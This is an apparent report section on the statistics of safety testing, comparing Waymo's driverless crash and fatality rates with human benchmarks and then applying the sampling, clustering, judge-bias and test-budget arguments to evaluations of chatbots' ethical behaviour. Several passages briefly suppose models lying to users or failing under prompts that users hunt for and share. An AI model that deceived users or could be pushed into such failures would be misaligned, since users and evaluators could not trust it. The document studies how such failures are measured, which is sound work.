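Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). By June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported more than 4 million miles a week across all its cities. At that rate, its fleet covers in six weeks what RAND's hypothetical fleet would cover in a year.

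*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's main peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85 percent. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less frequent, with a confidence interval from 87 to 99 percent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

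Waymo has since updated the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The counts below follow from the reductions it publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82 percent |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82 percent |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95 percent |

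These differences are far too large for chance to explain, but results for categories with few crashes remain uncertain even at this mileage. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, which is not a statistically significant difference. In Atlanta, they had driven 5.4 million miles by March without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have averaged about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, and would have had none about 30 percent of the time.

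Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, about 2.4 deaths would be expected in the 220 million miles it had driven by March 2026. A driver no safer than average would therefore have no deaths over that distance about 9 percent of the time (e^−2.4 ≈ 0.09). At 271.3 million miles, the expected number is 3.0 and the chance of no deaths is 5 percent.

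But people have died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*, an unofficial list, records a death in a San Francisco collision in January 2025. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) reports a third death in August 2026, after the period in the table. An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo. There may have been other deaths.

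Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its record should include these deaths. If there were only two through June 2026, the rate is 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 2.7, which includes the national rate of 1.09. Excluding crashes that other drivers caused would lower the count, but a fair comparison would then have to make the same exclusion for human drivers.

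### Why lesser crashes gave evidence sooner

Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so a difference in their rate can be detected after fewer miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) concluded that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two mildest classes of event. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts a study that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million driverless miles than human drivers have. The result for serious injuries followed at 56.7 million miles, and the comparison for deaths is still inconclusive at 271 million.

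Treating fewer injuries as evidence of fewer deaths assumes that a driverless car's injury crashes are not much deadlier than a human driver's. With 82 percent fewer injury crashes, Waymo's cars would lose their advantage in deaths only if each of those crashes were about five and a half times as likely to kill. The record so far suggests the opposite, since serious injuries have fallen by more than injuries in general. Deaths could also plausibly fall because Waymo's cars do not speed and have no drunk drivers. Alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal US crashes in the figures that Kalra and Paddock cite. In Waymo's simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

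This reasoning works less well for failures that human drivers do not have. A count of minor crashes would not have predicted what happened in San Francisco in 2023, when a car hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The taxi braked, but the woman ended up underneath. The taxi then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

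### What critics say about the benchmark and the roads

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the average human driver is too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also caution that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A stricter benchmark would require more miles. Excluding all alcohol-related deaths, while leaving the mileage unchanged, would cut the national death rate to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. Showing that a car is no worse than that would take about 466 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million.

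Newer cars protect people better than old ones, so Waymo's modern fleet could have fewer injury claims than human drivers even if it drove no more safely. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that tested this. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Professional drivers might be a closer match for a taxi service, but data on them are scarce. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco as a benchmark when Waymo had only about a million driverless miles there.

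Waymo's choice of roads also affects the comparison. Quartz, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that analysts point to the company's restriction to city streets that it has mapped in advance. The comparisons exclude freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, but the remaining roads still differ. In the IIHS study, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes (the limit was unknown for another 24 percent of the human drivers' crashes). Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury.

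Critics have also asked for more independent evaluations, and the IIHS study is one, although its mileage figures come from Waymo. Based on crash reports, the study included only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles through 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco.

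The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark, and the two analyses use very different ones. Waymo's analysis puts the human rate of injury crashes at 3.77 per million miles, while the IIHS analysis puts it at 1.49. The first rate is higher partly because it adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The IIHS analysis also counts fewer Waymo crashes, so both find a reduction of just over 80 percent, which is reassuring about the overall result. In San Francisco, however, Waymo's analysis finds a 90 percent reduction and the IIHS analysis finds 76 percent, over different periods.

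The comparison for deaths depends more on the benchmark because there are so few deaths. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice RAND's national rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and covers only city roads, excluding freeways. At the IIHS rate, an average driver would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and in two or fewer only 6 percent of the time. At the national rate, the chance of two or fewer is 43 percent.

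### Testing by scenario and in simulation

Dangerous moments are rare on public roads, so developers also create them on purpose. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose a situation, such as a car cutting in ahead, and describe it with variables such as speed, distance and weather. They then run the software on particular combinations of values, usually in a simulator. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues describes four unsolved problems with this method.

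Engineers have to decide when to stop testing. They can't test every possible combination of driving conditions, so they aim to cover every category at least once. But the number of categories depends on how they divide continuous quantities. Dividing speed into steps of 10 miles per hour instead of 5 halves the number of tests needed for "full" coverage, without making the car any safer.

Coverage alone does not show how much risk remains after testing, because it does not give a crash rate. Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random according to how often each scenario occurs in real driving, which requires data on those frequencies.

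The number of faults engineers have fixed is a poor guide to how much safer the car has become, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. A study of large IBM software systems found that more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Fixing a thousand of these prevents only as many failures as fixing one bug that causes a failure every five years. Scenario-based testing may find many rare faults and miss the common ones, whereas ordinary driving tends to find faults in proportion to how often they cause failures. The paper concludes that neither method is always better at finding the faults that matter.

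Finally, simulated driving may differ from real driving. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a simulator of natural traffic, reports about 6,000 test runs of the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. The planner crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave it perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the test left out perception errors. The human rate comes from real roads, and simulated traffic may be harder to drive in, which could explain some of the gap. More simulated miles would make the estimate more precise but would not correct such a bias.

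Accelerated testing aims to estimate how often crashes happen in real traffic from fewer test miles. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, began with a simulation of ordinary traffic, in which nearly every mile is uneventful. They trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a hostile maneuver and which one to make. These vehicles drive normally most of the time, and the testers weight the results to undo the effect of the added danger, a form of importance sampling. In simulated highway driving, the method reduced the testing required by several orders of magnitude while keeping the estimate unbiased. A thousandfold reduction would cut 275 million miles to 275,000. The estimate can still be wrong if the original simulation misrepresents ordinary traffic, because the weights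 correct only for the added hostile maneuvers.

### How far the comparison with ethical behavior holds

The RAND calculations carry over directly to AI systems, with scenarios in place of miles, but other parts of the comparison are weaker, starting with the unit of exposure. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and risk varies far more between conversations than between miles. If a chatbot's users start asking for more recipes, its failure rate per conversation falls although the model is no safer. Testers can avoid this by counting only conversations in which the failure could occur, such as those with a user in crisis, but they then have to identify those conversations.

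To calculate a failure rate, outsiders also need to know how much a system is used. US companies must report self-driving cars' crashes but not their mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated for companies other than Waymo, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to estimate the total US mileage of self-driving cars, at about 300 million, from Waymo's announcements and two estimates of its market share. Similarly, reports of chatbot failures can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of conversations.

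Driving has a human benchmark because governments have counted deaths and miles for decades. No comparable count exists of how often people lie or give dangerous advice per conversation. A developer can ask people to respond to the same scenarios as the model, but then has to measure both failure rates. Detecting a 20 percent difference between two low failure rates this way takes more than twice as many trials of the model as comparing it with a known rate, plus an equal number of trials with people. Otherwise, the developer has to choose an acceptable failure rate without a human benchmark, and people will disagree about what it should be.

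Crashes are easier to score than ethical failures, but a crash count still depends on which crashes it includes. In October 2025 a Waymo entered a freeway by mistake and stopped in the right lane. An SUV that tried to go around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes like this one, in which nothing touched the Waymo. Crash counts also miss other kinds of harm. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes how an officer had to move an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews. Such omissions are probably more common for ethical behavior, because someone deceived by a chatbot may never find out.

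For both self-driving cars and chatbots, a record built up over many software versions doesn't describe the newest one. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions, and the company says that dividing them by version would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. If a new version ran on the whole fleet, at 4 million miles a week, it would need about three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers on that measure. For deaths, it would need about 16 months without one. Waymo approves releases through a separate safety review rather than by mileage. A developer who replaces a chatbot every few months also has to justify each release with evidence other than its past record, or with tests that can be repeated quickly.

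Failures may also not be independent, because the cars share software. In April 2026, the robotaxis of the Chinese service Apollo Go appear to have shut down all at once across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Millions of miles without incident beforehand would be little evidence of how likely such a shutdown was. A chatbot faces the same risk when its provider changes one instruction for all users.

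Few drivers try to make a self-driving car crash. When Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes, it found one in which the other driver seemed to have hit the car on purpose. Some chatbot users, by contrast, search for prompts that cause failures and share the ones that work. The failure rate can then rise overnight without any change to the model, and a rate measured on last month's conversations will not reflect the new attack.

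AI developers' greatest advantage is speed. If a trial takes ten seconds and a developer runs a thousand at once, 275 million trials take about 32 days, while Waymo needed more than five years to drive almost as many miles. But most AI trials use scenarios that testers write or generate, so they resemble simulated miles and share the four problems that Zhao and colleagues raise. A random sample of real conversations, scored by a reliable judge, is closer to Waymo's record. A developer can collect one only after release, though the release can be gradual, as Waymo's was. If a developer whose product handles a million conversations a day first releases a new model to 1 percent of users, three days of conversations without a failure would be enough to rule out an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for those users.

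## What repeated testing shows about variation in results

In a sample of real conversations, nearly every trial comes from a different person with a different problem. Many test sets contain only a few dozen situations, each reworded many times, with several answers collected for each wording. As a result, 1,000 trials may hold much less information than 1,000 separate situations would. Researchers have measured how much less by repeating tests and changing one thing at a time.

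The simplest way to repeat a test is to send the model the same request again and let chance vary the answer. *The Instability of Safety* put 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). An AI judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests did not get the same label all 20 times. For Llama 3.1 8B, the five answers did not all get the same label on 5 percent of requests at temperature zero and 24 percent at temperature 1. Stability also depended heavily on topic. On 89 percent of requests about copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of Llama's 20 answers shared a label, whereas none of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable.

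### Variance between scenarios and within them

Evan Miller of Anthropic set out the statistics of such repetitions in a paper that many later evaluations follow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that combines the two sources of chance from the first section, the draw of scenarios and the luck of each answer:

variance of the overall score = (variance between scenarios + variance within a scenario / K) / n

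Here n is the number of scenarios and K is the number of answers to each. Increasing n shrinks both parts, but increasing K shrinks only the second.

In Miller's example, each answer passes or fails, and the scenarios' pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between scenarios is then 1/12 and the variance within a scenario is 1/6, so averaging K answers per scenario reduces the total variance to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value with one answer. Two answers per scenario remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, so 500 scenarios give no more precision than 1,500 scenarios answered once each, however many times the 500 are repeated.

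Repeating each scenario can reduce the variance even less if failures are concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose a model fails half the time on 2 percent of scenarios and never on the rest, for an average failure rate of 1 percent. The variance between scenarios is 0.0049 and the average variance within them is 0.0050, so even unlimited repetition would cut the total variance by only about half.

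Testers sometimes set the temperature to zero to remove the variance within scenarios, but Miller advises against this unless users will also get the model at temperature zero. In the example above, the model would always pass a scenario that it had passed 60 percent of the time, and always fail one that it had passed 40 percent of the time. The variance between scenarios triples to 1/4, which equals the earlier total variance with one answer per scenario, and repetition can no longer reduce it. The average can also change. If pass probabilities are spread evenly between one third and 1, the true pass rate is 67 percent but the rate at temperature zero is 75 percent. In tests of ethical behavior, this bias usually makes the model look better than it is, because a model that lies in 10 percent of its answers to a question will seem never to lie there. When the answer is a single word, a better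 option is to read off the probability that the model gives to each possible answer, which removes the variance within scenarios without changing the model's behavior.

Comparing two models on the same scenarios also saves trials, since both tend to struggle with the same ones and the shared difficulty cancels out. If the models' scores have a correlation of one third, and neither has any variance within scenarios, pairing them reduces the variance of the difference by a third. The number of scenarios needed is:

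n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

In this formula, δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance across scenarios of the difference between the two models' average scores, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of each model's scores within scenarios. With ω² at 1/9 and no variance within scenarios, a two-sided test with 80 percent power needs about 969 scenarios to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. Repetition helps more here because pairing removes some of the variance between scenarios. With 198 scenarios and the within-scenario variance of the earlier example, going from one answer per scenario to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

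### How many scenarios a set of related ones is worth

Scenarios that share a source form a cluster. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller calculated that the standard error of an Anthropic model's score was 0.44 points if the questions were treated as independent, but 1.34 points after accounting for clustering. Since variance is the square of the standard error, the score was about as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions. Clustering had a smaller effect on RACE-H, another reading test, where it raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

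Miller's clustered standard error starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (score of one − mean)(score of the other − mean)

The sum counts each pair twice. If questions in a cluster tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the variance rises.

Survey statisticians have a simpler formula for planning a test. Let m be the number of variants of each situation, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the scores of two variants of the same situation. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

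design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective number of scenarios is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. Suppose a tester writes 40 situations and rewords each one 25 times, which makes 1,000 prompts. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, and the prompts provide about as much information as 122 independent ones. More rewording barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of situations divided by ρ, which is about 133 here. The table shows the effective number for 1,000 prompts built in other ways.

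| How the 1,000 prompts arise | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 situations, one wording each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 situations, 5 wordings each | 714 | 455 | 263 |
| 40 situations, 25 wordings each | 294 | 122 | 56 |
| 10 situations, 100 wordings each | 92 | 33 | 14 |

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked such predictions against real results. The main test used school mathematics problems that a program generates from templates by changing names and numbers. When a small model answered 100 problems, each from a different template, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next. The standard deviation rose to 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten versions each of ten templates. Error bars that ignored the templates stayed the same width, so 95 percent confidence intervals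 contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

The correlation ρ in that experiment was about 0.74, but for programming tasks from the same software project, Qiu found a typical value of only 0.03. A value from one kind of test therefore shouldn't be used for another. Testers can't always estimate ρ from the test itself, either. A clustered standard error needs many clusters, and when all 40 programming tasks came from one project, intervals based on resampling whole projects never contained the true score. Even with many clusters, ρ can't be estimated from a safety test in which every trial passes, because the results don't differ between situations.

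Qiu proposes estimating ρ from a pilot or from earlier models. On the mathematics problems, a pilot with 15 other questions predicted that concentrating the test on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. The textbook design effect, which doesn't account for the limited pool of templates as this prediction did, gave only 2.77. Widening the error bars by the textbook factor still brought their coverage back to between 93 and 98 percent.

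### Why the usual error bars fail on small tests

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations, where the true pass rate is known, to check how often 95 percent intervals contain it. They drew 100 true pass rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the usual interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the results at random, did not fix this.

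An average over all pass rates understates how often the usual confidence interval misses the true rate in safety tests, where failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1 percent and the test has 100 scenarios, the interval contains the true rate only about 63 percent of the time. In most of the other cases, no failures occur and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The first is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. For an observed failure rate p̂ in n trials, with z = 1.96, its ends are:

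[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The second is a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For 3 failures in 90 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 1.1 to 9.3 percent and the Bayesian interval from 1.2 to 9.3 percent. The exact interval from the earlier section is slightly wider, from 0.7 to 9.4 percent.

None of these intervals accounts for clusters of related questions. In further simulations with such clusters, both the ordinary error bars and Miller's clustered ones were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each cluster had the right coverage. The effective number of scenarios is also only a rough guide when every prompt passes. In that case, treating the 1,000 reworded prompts as 122 independent ones gives an upper confidence bound of 2.4 percent on the failure rate. If the situations' failure rates follow a beta distribution,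 the kind that Bowyer and colleagues assume, and ρ is still 0.3, the bound is about 1.2 percent. Treating all 1,000 prompts as independent gives 0.3 percent, which is too optimistic by either calculation.

### How far answers to moral questions move

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues introduced a widely used method for testing models on moral questions. They asked a model about each dilemma in several question forms, with the options in both orders, and averaged the answers. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues were among several groups to show that the multiple-choice format influences how models answer tests of values. More recent experiments have measured these effects on newer models and larger sets of dilemmas.

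*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. An AI model rewrote each post in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. The researchers compared each verdict with the same model's most common verdict over three runs of the original post. They also tested 100 of the original posts with different instructions and the text unchanged.

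| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5 percent |
| A remark that pushes blame one way | 10.8 percent |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3 percent |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8 percent |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5 percent |
| No instructions or fixed verdicts, only the story | 55.0 percent |

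For comparison, three runs of the unchanged text disagreed on 8.3 percent of posts. The paper concludes that trivial edits have no effect beyond chance. This conclusion slightly favors the models, because one run disagrees with the majority less often than three runs disagree among themselves, but the other effects are too large for this to matter. Models that reason at length before answering were also affected, with four of them changing 19 percent of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

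The 55 percent figure calls for more caution. When the models didn't have to choose from fixed verdicts, they gave free-form advice, which another AI model sorted into categories. Two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed only 66 percent of the time, so some of the apparent changes are probably sorting errors. But the overall shift is hard to dismiss, because the share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38 to 9 percent. A test with forced verdicts would give a poor picture of a chatbot that mostly offers sympathy and practical advice.

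The order of the options can change a test's result. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two violations of moral principles was worse. They used seven principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty, and repeated the test at six levels of severity, with every pair in both orders. From the probabilities of each model's first word, they worked out whether its choices formed a ranking of the principles. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with the same result at three of the six levels.

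Averaging hid this variation. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity and order, four of the five models had nearly the same sensible ranking, with violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 individual sets that went into it. An average over both orders is the right way to summarize how often a model chooses one option, but it does not show that the model holds a stable set of priorities.

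Sampling also affects the results of values surveys. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of real respondents. One measure was the mean squared difference from the national average, with all answers rescaled to a 0–1 scale. This difference is 0.009 between the United States and Britain, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. When the Mistral model reasoned before answering, its difference from Americans was 0.022 if it sampled its answers at random and 0.188 if it always picked the most likely word. Depending on the setting, the same model seemed either close to American opinion or further from it than Germans are from Iranians. Libovický recommends sampling dozens of answers.

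Rewording shifts political scores too. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reworded the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, by translating them into German and back. For four of the five models, this moved the economic score in English by 0.9 to 2.5 points on a scale from −10 to 10. GPT-3.5 had seemed 2.1 points further right in one language than in another, but the difference disappeared with the new wording. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each survey question and found that even capitalizing "God" or using the British spelling "organisation" sometimes changed models' answers.

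Not every experiment finds such instability. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 15,000 multiple-choice questions about real requests for advice, using five versions of the instructions. Each option expressed a different value. Across the five versions, the share of choices that went to each value varied by only 2.5 percent of its average, compared with 9.3 percent for scores on a traditional questionnaire. This is good evidence that concrete decisions give steadier results than questions about abstract values. But the researchers reworded only the instructions, not the situations, and each share is an average over thousands of questions, so changes in individual answers can cancel out.

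*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) shows that such changes do cancel out. In the study, models chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. Shuffling the cases or swapping the two patients' positions changed some individual choices, but the models' overall priorities among traits such as age and drinking mostly held. A pass rate over many scenarios can therefore be fairly stable even though a particular user might get different advice tomorrow.

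### When a changed answer is a proper response

Defenders of the models can reply that good moral judgment should respond to details. Many people see stealing medicine for a stranger and stealing it for one's own child as different acts. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how models respond to such details, using 302 dilemmas from Scherrer and colleagues' collection. They made the benefits of breaking a moral rule explicit, described the victims' suffering more vividly, or replaced strangers with family. For each version, they averaged 60 answers, ten for each combination of three question forms and two option orders, so that these factors and random variation would not distort the comparison.

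Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. When 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas, their answers shifted by similar amounts, about 12 points for family, 11 for suffering and 8 for explicit benefits. A model that gave identical answers to every version would be less like people, but not necessarily worse. For example, a legal assistant perhaps ought to ignore whether the person who broke the law was helping a relative.

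Instructions in a prompt can also change what a model is being asked to do. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) offered 12 models two opposing choices, a compromise and a way of reframing the problem. Every model chose the compromise and the reframing more often when the prompt emphasized resolving the conflict than when it was neutral. It would be odd to count this shift as an error, since the models did what the prompt emphasized.

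Some changes are harder to classify. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people check 100 of their rewritten posts, and both found the central conflict intact in all of them. But the researchers acknowledge that retelling a story in the third person can subtly change who seems responsible or what people seem to have intended. It also omits the fact that the person asking for a verdict is the one who acted. Some of the 24 percent may be a reasonable response to these differences.

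The objection shows that not every changed answer is a failure, but it doesn't excuse answers that change because of spelling, option order or the place of the instructions. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) says that answers should not differ drastically when the meaning stays the same. Testers can address the objection by deciding before the test which changes to a scenario ought to matter. Variation caused by the other changes is measurement error, which averaging reduces. Versions that differ in a morally relevant way are separate scenarios, and testers should report them separately or weight them by how often they occur in real use. Averaging them equally could hide a high failure rate in one kind of situation.

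### Why more scenarios do not average out a judge

Any bias in how a judge labels answers affects every trial, so adding scenarios does not remove it. *The Instability of Safety* had two AI judges label the same answers from Llama. The answers were inconsistent for 32 percent of requests by one judge's labels and 27 percent by the other's.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derived the consequence for benchmarks of general chat quality, from 350,000 judgments by nine AI judges. The relevant quantity is reliability, the share of variance in the systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them. Some judges favor certain systems regardless of the question. If σ²_s is the variance between systems and σ²_sj is the variance from this favoritism, then a single judge's reliability approaches a ceiling as the number of questions grows:

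ceiling = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

On MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions, the ceiling was 0.60 across all nine judges and 0.80 across the six current ones. The higher figure is fairer because the other three included a deliberately weak judge. Adding a second judge can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 questions to match what two judges achieved with 30.

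Asking judges to pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, raised the ceiling to 0.99. But a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Unlike favoritism, this bias is easy to cancel by showing every pair in both orders.

Safety tests have the same problem. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges score 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The judges called 94 percent of the answers safe and disagreed mainly about the rest. Differences between judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance of the average score, disagreements about particular answers for 17 percent, and judges' different reactions to the wording of their instructions for 12 percent. Differences between the answers themselves accounted for only 21 percent.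 The wording of the judges' instructions had a negligible average effect, but this doesn't conflict with the experiments on reworded dilemmas, which changed the wording of the dilemmas themselves.

### Dividing a budget between scenarios, wordings, answers and judges

Educational researchers have long had to decide whether to spend money on more exam questions or more examiners. To do this they use generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. As *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, the theory replaces a single error term with a separate variance for each source of error, such as raters, questions and occasions. Testers first run a pilot in which they vary every source and estimate the variance from each. They then calculate how precise the full test would be under different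 designs and choose the best one they can afford.

Suppose a pilot puts a chatbot's failure rate at about 10 percent. A single trial then has a variance of 0.09, which the pilot splits into five parts: 0.030 between scenarios, 0.015 between wordings of a scenario, 0.035 between answers to the same wording, 0.0004 between judges and 0.0096 from judges disagreeing about particular scenarios. For n scenarios, w wordings of each, k answers to each wording and j judges who score every answer, the variance of the measured failure rate is:

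0.030/n + 0.015/(nw) + 0.035/(nwk) + 0.0004/j + 0.0096/(nj)

The table shows the standard error for several ways of spending 1,200 judgments.

| Scenarios | Wordings of each | Answers to each wording | Judges | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 400 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.7 points |
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3.3 points |

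The variance between judges is much smaller than the other components, but it is the only one that adding scenarios does not reduce. With one judge, the standard error cannot fall below 2 points however many scenarios the testers add. Using three judges on a third as many scenarios is therefore better than using one judge on all of them. The design with 40 scenarios is the worst, even though it has ten times as many wordings.

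These designs assume that a new scenario costs nothing to write. If one costs as much as c trials, and ρ is the correlation between trials of the same scenario, a standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of trials per scenario:

trials per scenario = √[c × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

For ρ = 0.3 and a scenario that costs as much as 20 trials, this comes to about seven trials per scenario. Testers should use a new wording for each trial, because that averages out the effects of wording as well as those of chance.

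Real pilot studies lead to different designs for different tests. On the AILuminate answers, Messing calculated that using three judges with three versions of their instructions would cut the standard error by 49 percent compared with one judge and one version, at nine times the cost. Adding two more versions and eight repetitions would have cost 120 times as much as using one judge and one version, and cut the error by only another 5 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, differences between questions made up about 80 percent of the variance, so the best plan was to use every available question before trying new wordings.

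Adding judges makes a result more precise but not necessarily more accurate, since all of them may miss the same kind of deception. The pilot also has to contain some failures. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a pilot of 100 independent trials would contain no failures about 90 percent of the time. The testers would then have to take the variances from earlier models or from a milder kind of failure, and assume that the serious kind is spread across scenarios in the same way.

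## What published evaluations are large enough to support

Readers of a safety report can work out what claims a test is large enough to support. In July 2026, Kaur did this for eight widely used suites (fixed sets of test items), each with 250 to 2,100 items.

### Eight suites and two kinds of claim

Kaur first simulated a comparison between an old model that fails 1 percent of the time and a new one that fails half as often. The chance that a suite would detect the improvement ranged from 14.9 to 59.3 percent, well below the usual 80 percent target. If the old model failed 8 percent of the time, half of the suites would reach the target. The audit also reports the chance that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass every item. The table gives both results for four of the suites, with the upper confidence bound on the failure rate that passing every item would support.

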